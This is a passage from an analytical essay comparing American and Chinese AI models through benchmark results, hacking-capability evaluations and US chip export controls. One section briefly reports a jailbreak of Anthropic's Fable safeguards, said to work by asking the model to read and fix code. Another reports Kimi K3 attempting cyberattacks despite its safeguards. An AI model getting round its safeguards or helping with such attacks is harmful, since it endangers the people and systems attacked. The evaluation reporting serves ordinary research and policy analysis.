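| Best general-purpose models | Several months or more behind | Clear overall lead |
| Downloads of open-weight models on Hugging Face | Ahead | Behind |
| Direct revenue from models | Much lower | Much higher |
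| Humanoid robots | One company, Unitree, made over 5,000 in 2025 | May struggle to produce on a similar scale |
| Self-driving technology | Behind the American leaders | Waymo and Tesla widely regarded as the best |
| AI models that control robots | Behind the best American developers | Google DeepMind and Physical Intelligence among the leaders |

China's clearest advantages are in manufacturing and in getting other people to use its models. Teams from Japan to Africa build on Chinese models because they perform well and cost little, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. China also has deep supply chains for batteries, sensors, phones and electric cars, and robots use many of the same parts. Local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots by hand to produce training data.

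China's lead in robots is easy to exaggerate. Five thousand humanoids is a small number for a manufacturing country of its size, and the carmakers Xiaomi and NIO were still experimenting with them on their assembly lines. The figure shows that a Chinese company can make these machines in quantity, but it is little evidence that they do useful work. The United States also leads in self-driving, so China is not ahead in every use of AI in the physical world.

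Still, a Chinese lead in using AI would matter a great deal if Jeffrey Ding is right that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it. The United States could always have the best model and fall behind in productivity anyway. American policy would need to put more effort into training workers, helping ordinary firms adopt AI, and making robots, none of which depends on releasing the next frontier model a few months sooner. Stricter chip controls would not help much with these goals either, though they could slow Chinese adoption, because companies need chips to run models as well as to train them.

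If Sacks is right about armies of drones and robots, a country that can build them cheaply in large numbers might also have a military advantage, even if their software is six months old. The United States would have to respond by building more factories, because a better chatbot would not offset that advantage.

All this assumes that AI will keep behaving like electricity. If recursive self-improvement arrives and the leader's models pull away, a country with more robots but weaker models could gain much less from its factories than it hoped, and Beijing would have misjudged the technology. Chinese leaders may be making that mistake now. But if so, they are not running the race that Americans fear, and Washington has more freedom than it thinks to choose its pace.

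## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Trump's tolerance for guardrails and Amodei's limit on pacing both depend on how far ahead American models are, and published estimates of that lead range from almost nothing to about a year. In April 2026 Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) judged that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". Within three weeks CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, put the best Chinese model it had tested about eight months behind. Both reported real results, but they used different tests and measured the gap in different units.

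### Points and months

Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks scored the same way for every model. The point gap is the difference between the best American and best Chinese models' scores on the same benchmark on the same date. The time gap is the number of months by which Chinese models trail American ones.

To estimate the lag in months, one can divide the point gap by the number of points the best American models gain each month, though the result is rough. If American scores rise by one point a month and the best Chinese model is seven points behind, the lag is about seven months. If American progress then doubles to two points a month and the lag stays at seven months, the point gap grows to 14. The point gap nearly disappears when a benchmark becomes so easy that every good model scores close to 100%, even if Chinese models are far behind on harder work.

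### What the 2.7% figure measures

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the top American model led the top Chinese one by 2.7% in March. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503, which is 39 points, or 2.7%, above the 1,464 of the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview.

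The percentage means very little, because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. Arena estimates each model's strength from the votes, then multiplies by 400 and adds 1,000 so that the numbers look like chess ratings. It calls this step "purely cosmetic". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) instead sets the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at exactly 1,000. If Arena had not added its 1,000, the two models would have scored 503 and 464, and the same American lead would have been 8.4%. If it had added 11,000, the lead would have been 0.3%.

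Only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. Under the Elo formula, the stronger model's expected share of the votes is 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400)), where Δ is the difference in ratings and a tie counts as half a vote for each model. The American model's 39-point lead gives it an expected share of about 56%. In May 2023, GPT-4 led Vicuna-13B, then the best open-weight model, by 174 points, which gives an expected share of about 73%.

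A 56–44 split is small, and "effectively closed" fairly describes what most people notice when they ask a chatbot an everyday question. Reporters took the phrase to mean more. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) compared the 2.7% gap with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, but those older gaps came from several other benchmarks and were measured in different units.

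Measured by Arena ratings, Chinese models were at least nine months behind in the last week of November 2026. The American lead was 39 points again, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking on a Chinese technology site. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,527, give or take 10, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had 1,488, give or take 4. No Chinese model had reached the 1,503 still held by Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February.

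That figure exaggerates in the other direction. American companies had raised the top rating by only 24 points since March, and Claude Fable 5.2, which leads a harder ranking by a clear margin, sat one point below Opus 4.6. Arena's voters can barely detect nine months of Anthropic's progress, so the site is a poor measure of how far anyone trails.

### Epoch AI's count in months

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On this index DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, passed OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, a lag of about four months. R1 did not reach the full o1, released in December 2024. One of Alibaba's Qwen3 models passed o1 in July 2025, about seven months after its release. Much of the DeepSeek shock came from the belief that R1 had caught up with o1, which would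 have meant a lag of weeks. On Arena, R1 nearly matched o1, with 1,400 points to o1's 1,405.

Epoch AI calculated, using data up to December 2025, that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier of its index over that period was American.

Any single lag in this series is uncertain. Epoch scores R1 at 139.3, with an interval of 136.9 to 141.2, and the Qwen3 model at 145.3, with an interval of 141.9 to 148.4. The best American score rose about a point a month, from 146.8 (OpenAI's o3, April 2025) to 154.0 (Google's Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025). R1's interval therefore spans roughly four months of American progress, and a lag estimated at four months could easily have been two or six. The American scores have intervals too. The seven-month average is steadier because it draws on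 several comparisons.

A lag also can't be fully measured until Chinese models catch up. Three of the strongest from the last months of 2025, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2, all scored about 145, still below what o3 had reached in April. CAISI found a similar plateau that November, when it judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model up to then but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. An average of only completed lags would leave this one out, and would probably be too low because unfinished lags tend to be the longest.

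By then Gemini 3 Pro was nearly nine points ahead of Qwen3-Max. That is only about 6% in score, but at a rate of one point a month it is almost nine months of progress.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, soon after its release, on nine benchmarks in five fields: cyberattack, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It ran the model on rented servers with the settings DeepSeek recommended, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its setup. It had committed to the list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which V4 did well.

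CAISI combined the results using a method from research on school exams. Each model has an ability and each task a difficulty. The chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between the two, and is one half when they are equal. On CAISI's scale, a model with 400 more points has ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each plus or minus 28. The 460-point difference means about 14 times the odds, so on a task where V4 succeeds half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

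The individual results differ enormously:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (advanced high school mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (advanced high school mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing public software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
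| PortBench, private (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4 beat Opus 4.6 on the mathematics contests and came close to GPT-5.5, but these scores are poor evidence that China has caught up. The benchmarks are saturated, with the best models scoring so high that the tests can no longer separate them. Faulty questions make this worse, because a model can reason correctly and still be marked wrong. Stanford HAI cited a review of nine popular benchmarks that found between 2% and 42% of the questions invalid.

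V4 did much worse on PortBench and on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, whose tasks are not public. A public benchmark's questions and answers can end up in a model's training data, and developers can also train models on similar problems without copying any. Stanford HAI pointed out that such exposure inflates scores. The problem is not limited to Chinese models. In 2025 Meta was accused of tuning special versions of Llama 4 for Arena and perhaps training on test questions, which it disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) argued that Arena rankings may partly reflect adaptation to the site.

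DeepSeek's own report made V4 look about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found it comparable to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. Most of that six-month disagreement comes from which benchmarks each reported. CAISI also found that V4 was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price, on five of the seven benchmarks CAISI could compare.

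CAISI is not neutral. Its parent agency, NIST, describes it as a key part of efforts to advance American leadership in AI, and Trump's AI Action Plan instructs it to publish evaluations of Chinese models. CAISI has not published PortBench, so outsiders can't check it. CAISI also ran the Chinese model on its own servers but normally reaches American models through cloud services, so an American company could in principle see the private questions. These are reasons to compare its results with those of other testers, several of which, including a Chinese one, also found a considerable gap.

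The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported the V4 result as a sign that Chinese models were losing ground. CAISI's written findings described only an American lead that tends to be about eight months, which is closer to a constant lag than a growing one.

### GLM-5.2, two months later

In June 2026 Zhipu (Z.ai) released GLM-5.2 and said its coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two of Anthropic's latest models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the best open-weight model at its release and that its overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in December 2025.

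Zhipu's claim did not hold on PortBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 42%. Opus 4.6, which is older than either of the models Zhipu named, scored 60% in an earlier CAISI test. On the mathematics benchmarks GLM-5.2 scored between 95% and 99% when CAISI used a prompt that Zhipu supplied, and 5–10% lower without it.

The apparent gap shrank from eight months to six in just two months, but part of that change may come from the choice of tests. CAISI assessed V4 in five fields and GLM-5.2 in four, leaving out abstract reasoning, in which V4 had been weak. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 did no better than V4.

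The lag also varies with the timing of releases. It is shortest when a strong Chinese model comes out, then grows daily until the next one. V4 matched a model from August 2025, so by mid-June, if no other Chinese model had overtaken it, the lag on CAISI's reckoning had grown to about ten months. The release of GLM-5.2 cut it to six. Journalists mostly ask how far behind China is when a new Chinese model appears, so published figures tend to be near the lag's lowest point.

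### Skill at cyberattack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's model-testing body, has measured how far Chinese models lag in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on long attacks against simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like American models four months older, and V4 Pro like one five months older. In the simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model nearly seven months older, while V4 Pro fell short of one seven months older. Overall, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

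These results do not include the biggest recent change. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had ever seen. The institute warned that its figures did not predict whether open models would make similar jumps.

In July, tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 gave an early measure of the gap. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests, including ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and scores how powerful an attack it can build from each. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3, 24.4% for GLM-5.2, and an average of 76.2% for the top American models, which UK AISI and CAISI did not name. The most severe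 kind of attack lets the hacker run any code on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 achieved it for none of the 41 flaws, and the American models achieved it for 20 on average.

The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models finished in six and seven of theirs.

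The 44-point gap on ExploitBench also reflects a short lag, with Kimi K3 only about three to five months behind. It beat GLM-5.2, whose hacking ability CAISI had matched to that of February's Opus 4.6, but fell short of April's GPT-5.5, which had scored 41% on ExploitBench in CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment. The gap in points is so large because American models improved so quickly over those months.

The institutes called the assessment preliminary and based Kimi K3's overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone. GLM-5.2's score on that benchmark moved from 21% to 24% between CAISI's July reports, so differences of a few points mean little. The simulated network also had no defenders. However, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a separate test by the security company Irregular, reached similar results. Kimi K3 was much more reliable than earlier open-weight models but produced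 no verified solution on the hardest set of challenges.

These tests also ran the American models with their safeguards switched off. The versions available to ordinary customers may refuse to help with a cyberattack, whereas Kimi K3 attempted attacks despite its safeguards. The practical gap for a criminal is therefore smaller than 44 points.

### Kimi's fall from fourth to twelfth

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, combines several benchmarks into an index that journalists quote widely. Its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a score of 60 at the end of April. The best open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, scored 54, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52. By late October the gap had halved to 3 points, and Moonshot's updated model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had risen to fourth in the world.

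On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the index, dropping some older tests and adding new ones, including FrontierCode 2.0, which measures whether the person in charge of a software project would accept the model's changes. For the first time, tests with private questions or answers made up most of the index (60%). Although the models themselves had not changed, the lead over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46.

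American companies then released new models, and by early December Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon had 62, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47. Kimi ranked twelfth, and no Chinese model was in the top ten. Very roughly, 3 points of the 18-point gap between Claude and Kimi existed before the tests changed, 9 came with the new tests, and 6 came from American progress in the following weeks. These figures are rough because the old and new scales are not strictly comparable.

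Whether the rebuilt index is fairer depends on what people want from a model. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why have American models pulled ahead again?"), the AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) thought the change reasonable, although it dropped his country's best model eight places. He thought a model's core ability now lies in doing complicated programming, working alone for long periods and solving hard scientific problems, and that older benchmarks had hidden a gap in these skills. Artificial Analysis also gives 15% of the index to a test that checks factual knowledge and penalises invented answers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* listed this test among the areas where Chinese models lost ground.

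SuperCLUE, a Chinese evaluator with no obvious reason to favor American companies, found a similar gap. In November it tested 19 models on programming, mathematical reasoning, long documents, following instructions and avoiding invented facts. HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026) reported 73.62 points for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 71.76 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, 61.46 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 58.95 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

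By contrast, a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis from October put the gap at its lowest level yet. Mint reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark against 83.4 for Anthropic's model, a difference of 3%, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. Only three of the 15 models in the ranking were Chinese. The analyst concluded that the narrowing gap cast doubt on long-term American supremacy. But an updated version of the same DeepSeek model was at least 12 points behind Opus 5.5 on the rebuilt Artificial Analysis index, and V4.1 Flash was a fifth behind the leader on SuperCLUE. LiveBench may favour questions on which models are converging, or DeepSeek may have prepared better for it. Either way, a single benchmark is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

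### Models that companies hold back

Nearly all these measurements start from the day a company lets outsiders use a model, but companies have their best models before then. Epoch's data show that OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not sell access to it until April 2025. Counted from the announcement, the Chinese models of late 2025 that fell just short of o3 were about a year behind, rather than eight months. The version OpenAI sold may have differed from the one it announced. Chinese companies presumably hold models back too, and no outsider knows which side is holding back more.

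Safety work delays releases. If American developers spend three extra months testing a finished model, Chinese models will seem to catch up by three months on every public ranking, even though the American lead inside company laboratories will not have changed. An official who looks only at the rankings could mistake the delay for Chinese progress and demand less caution.

### Whether the lag is widening

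| Date | Measured by | Best Chinese result | American comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Stanford HAI, from Arena | DeepSeek-R1, 1,400 | o1, 1,405 | 5 points |
| 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Successive models | Successive models | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| March 2026 | Stanford HAI, from Arena | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, 1,464 | Claude Opus 4.6, 1,503 | 39 points |
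| April 2026 | Artificial Analysis, old index | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro, 54 | GPT-5.5, 60 | 6 points |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Level with GPT-5 | 8 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Level with GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| July 2026 | AISI, hacking only | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Level with models from late 2025 and early 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI, ExploitBench | Kimi K3, 32.2% | Top American models, 76.2% | 44 points |
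| October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, in Mint | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 81.1 | Anthropic's model, 83.4 | 2.3 points (3%) |
| 27 October 2026 | Artificial Analysis, new index | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 12 points |
| November 2026 | SuperCLUE, in HK01 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 61.46 | Gemini 4 Argon, 73.62 | 12 points |
| Late November 2026 | Arena, in IT之家 | Kimi K3, 1,488 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,527 | 39 points |
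| Early December 2026 | Artificial Analysis, in 祁 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | 18 points |

Until the autumn of 2026, the lag showed no sign of widening. Testers who measured it in months found that it stayed about the same or shrank a little. Since late October, the evidence has suggested that it is widening. Between the end of October and early December, the American lead on the rebuilt Artificial Analysis index grew from 12 points to 18, with Kimi K3.1 Pro still the best Chinese model. The December ranking used a slightly revised version of the index, which may be why Kimi's score moved from 46 to 47, so about a point of the change in the lead means little.

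That is about six weeks of data, little more than one round of releases. Tom's Hardware reported that Epoch had put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Opus 5.5, which is Epoch's long-run average, though Anthropic has released a stronger model since. The same article warned of a lag of up to nine months, but that is a projection. It starts from Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and assumes that tighter chip rules and stronger defences against distillation will widen the gap.

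Chinese models probably trailed American ones in general ability by six to eight months for most of 2026, and the gap may have been closer to nine by December. Sacks's range of six to nine months fits the measurements better than Trump's figure of a year. If somebody runs the next flagship model from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba on the private benchmarks, the results will show whether the autumn was a pause between Chinese releases or the start of a longer lag.

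The difference in what the models can do could grow even if the lag in months stayed constant. If American models are improving faster than before, a seven-month lag means a larger difference in ability than it used to. In hacking, one model could not fully exploit any of 41 browser flaws, while models perhaps three to five months ahead of it could fully exploit about half.

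## Chips and export controls

Chinese developers have capable researchers, plenty of electricity and the published work of their American rivals, but they are short of advanced chips. The US government has tried to keep them short since 2022. Since January 2025 it has changed its mind several times about how strict to be, partly because Americans disagree about whether selling chips to China shortens or prolongs the American lead.

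### How compute becomes capability

The most visible use of compute is the training run, in which thousands of chips adjust a model's parameters for weeks or months. More compute allows a bigger model, more data, or more of the later training in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. Researchers also need chips before that run to test ideas, most of which fail, and a company that can test ten at once will usually find a good one sooner. After release, the model runs on chips every time somebody uses it. A company short of chips must choose between doing research and serving customers, whose payments help fund the next chips.

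In *America and China*, a November 2026 essay for Freedom Frequency, the China analyst Dan Wang observes that many Chinese researchers move to American companies partly because they get far more computing power there. He thinks compute is China's one giant constraint, and that without this constraint China would have almost every other advantage.

A rough calculation shows how long a shortage of chips might delay a developer. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for any given ability every eight months. A developer with a seventh of its rival's compute would then need nearly three halvings, or about 22 months, to match the rival's model. The measured lag is only about six to nine months. Methods may be improving faster than I have assumed, but Chinese developers also catch up by learning from American models and renting chips abroad. Comparing national totals is also a little misleading,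 because several American companies split the American total and use much of it to serve customers.

### Seven times as much, or sixteen

Wang wrote that the United States has "roughly seven times as much compute capacity as China", but he gave no source or method. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had put the advantage at about 16 times. The United States would have about 88% of the two countries' combined compute on Wang's figure and 94% on the higher one.

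The two estimates could both be right if they count different things. If American companies own 16 units of compute for every unit in China, and Chinese companies rent one more unit in Malaysia, the ratio of what each side can use falls to eight. Smuggled chips have a similar effect, and nobody outside the trade knows how many there are. Estimates also depend on whether they count chips or processing power, since a new Nvidia chip has as much processing power as many older or Chinese ones. The public evidence doesn't allow an estimate of the American lead in compute much more precise than seven to 16 times.

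The American advantage is probably growing. Wang thinks so, and spending figures support that view. Chan told Congress in April that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, more than 35 times what Alibaba plans to invest in AI in an average year. Alibaba is only one Chinese company, and the American total includes things other than AI chips, but the gap would still be large after adjusting for both.

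### Why China can't simply make its own

China's difficulties begin with lithography, the use of light to print a circuit's pattern on a disc of silicon called a wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. American pressure has kept those machines out of China. Chinese factories use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use a longer wavelength and cannot print such fine lines in one pass. The factories therefore split each fine layer into several patterns and print them one after another, a technique called multi-patterning. This works, but every extra pass costs money and must line up almost perfectly with the one before.

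Extra steps lower the yield, which is the share of chips on a wafer that work. In the simplest model, the yield is e^(−AD), where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. AI chips are unusually large, so defects lower their yield the most. For a chip of 8 square centimetres, 0.1 defects per square centimetre gives a yield of about 45%, while 0.3 gives about 9%. Designers can make some faulty chips usable by switching off the damaged parts, so real losses are smaller. Even so, Chan considers the capacity to make advanced chips China's main near-term bottleneck and attributes it largely to the restrictions on equipment.

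The third difficulty is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. A model has to read its active parameters from memory for every piece of text it produces, so a fast processor with slow memory sits idle much of the time. South Korean and American companies dominate the supply. The United States added HBM to its export controls in December 2024, in a rule that the law firm Squire Patton Boggs said was apparently meant to prevent loopholes.

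The Chinese company Huawei has had to work around all three problems. Specifications that Tom's Hardware published in late November show how far behind its upcoming Ascend 950DT chip is:

| | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia Rubin R200 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed (quadrillion operations per second) | 2 | 35, or 50 when generating answers |
| Memory | 144 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory speed | 4 TB a second | 19 to 22 TB a second |

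Huawei is trying to compensate for its slower chips by producing them in large numbers. Chan reported that the company expected to make 750,000 of a related chip, the 950PR, in 2026, and that another Chinese company, Cambricon, planned to deliver 500,000 chips. If the 950PR computes as fast as the 950DT, those 750,000 chips would match about 43,000 Rubins in peak speed. The largest American data centres each hold hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Huawei also connects its chips into systems such as the CloudMatrix 384, which perform well but use more power than comparable American systems.

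Chinese chips supplied 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, and Huawei made about half of them. Before 2023, Nvidia alone had 90% or more of that market. Chinese factories aim to increase their output of advanced wafers fivefold within one to two years. The chipmaker SMIC is testing the first Chinese-made DUV machine of the more advanced "immersion" type, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, though Chan expects commercial use to be years away. Wang thinks Chinese chips will take at least another decade to come close to the leading American ones. Such forecasts have often been wrong in this industry, but to catch up, Chinese factories would have to improve their machines, yields and memory at the same time.

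### Reversals on selling chips

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the long-term trend as clearly towards stricter controls, "albeit in fits and starts". But since January 2025, the government has loosened controls at least as often as it has tightened them.

| Date | Decision | Chinese access |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Biden administration issues the diffusion rule, with worldwide limits on AI chips | Tighter |
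| April 2025 | Trump administration requires a licence for Nvidia's H20, which stops sales | Tighter |
| May 2025 | It announces that it will not enforce the diffusion rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | It says it will allow H20 sales after all | Looser |
| September 2025 | It extends restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates | Tighter |
| November 2025 | It suspends the affiliates rule for a year | Looser |
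| December 2025 | Trump approves sales of the H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | It restricts the renting of chips in other countries | Tighter |

The administration banned the H20 in April 2025 and reversed the ban about three months later. The affiliates rule lasted even less time. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, suspended it until 9 November 2026 as part of a trade truce with Beijing.

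The H200 was a bigger concession because it is a much better chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put Trump's decision into effect on 15 January. Until then the agency had presumed it would refuse licences for such chips, but now it would consider each application for the H200, similar chips such as AMD's MI325X, and weaker ones. Nvidia's best chips stayed off limits. The exporter had to certify that sales to China would not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers needed. An independent American laboratory had to test samples of every shipment, and China could receive no more than half as many of each chip as American customers had.

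That cap could have let a great deal of computing power into China. The department measures chips by "total processing performance", which is roughly speed multiplied by the precision of the arithmetic. The H200 scores about 16,000, and by my calculation Huawei's Ascend 950DT scores about 8,000. If American customers had bought a million H200s, the rule would have allowed 500,000 to go to China. Those would have had as much processing power as a million 950DTs, and more than Huawei planned to produce all year.

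The administration approved the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. The official American position in July 2026 was that shipments had been minimal. Chinese companies wanted the chips, but according to Wang, Beijing restricts Nvidia products to make them buy Chinese ones. The effects of large sales therefore remained unknown.

### An export control on a model

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models themselves. It ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5, a model with exceptional hacking ability, or Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards for public use. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

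The government had learned of a possible "jailbreak", a way to get past Fable's safeguards. Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Amazon had found it. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which publicly available models could also do. The company supported a government power to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law. In March 2025, Anthropic had asked for export restrictions on certain model weights.

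The department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on future releases. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the approval of Fable as a way to strengthen American leadership in AI. Also in June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, without an export order.

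The order's legal basis was doubtful. In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), lawyers from Mayer Brown noted that the department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. The order treated using a model over the internet as one. It relied partly on rules about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied them to foreigners everywhere. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

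China was one of the department's worries, but the dispute was mainly about safety, and the government settled it with a trade power because it had no safety law to use. The government also did not create a lasting control on models. The diffusion rule had controlled the weights of certain advanced models, but the administration formally removed that control in November, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

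### The rule on rented chips

A Chinese company that cannot import Nvidia chips can rent time on them in another country. American guidance had treated these rentals as a service and did not restrict them. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control such rentals. The department later acted even though the bill had not become law.

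The new rule took effect on 19 November. Suppliers of advanced chips need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of total processing performance. The limit is equal to about 750 of Nvidia's H100s or 330 of its newer chips. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work between sites. Operators who already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Chip exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now generally need a licence too.

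Several leaks of chips to China had embarrassed the administration. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reported that some of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips had turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom. It also reported that Nvidia had just told operators to get at least 51% of their business from non-Chinese companies, which still allowed almost half to come from Chinese ones. The Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) noted that the rule came days after Jensen Huang briefly resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. He had faced scrutiny over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reported that Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's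 White House, thought this controversy had driven the rule.

The administration was divided over the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), unusually attributed the writing of the bureau's own rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) took this as a sign of the split and pointed out that the bureau had previously supported the bill, apparently on the premise that it needed new powers. A court might agree that it needed them. Beijing accused Washington of breaking understandings between the two countries and promised unspecified measures.

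Within two weeks, reports said the rule was hurting Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, said that Z.ai (Zhipu) had missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and that the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. Moonshot, which trains its models mainly on chips it rents abroad, feared that losing all overseas access could extend the usual six months between its major releases to 12 or more and delay Kimi K4 until about the middle of 2027. It had reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia and was looking for capacity in Europe.

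Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was already late when the chip rule arrived, though its delay is often described as an effect of the rule. One of the sources blamed the delay partly on American companies' better defences against distillation. Only the further delay, into 2027, would come from the chip rule, and that delay is a forecast. Moonshot's delay is also a forecast, and for the worst case. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so if it releases K4 in early 2027, the rule will have mattered less than Moonshot's staff feared.

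### Sell or deny

Nvidia and its allies say chip sales to China fund American research and keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology rather than Huawei's. That dependence would come largely from Nvidia's software platform, CUDA, because its users would find it expensive to switch. Opponents argue that each chip sold helps China catch up. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the November rule, saying, "Our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy." Taken literally, his statement would still allow sales of the H200.

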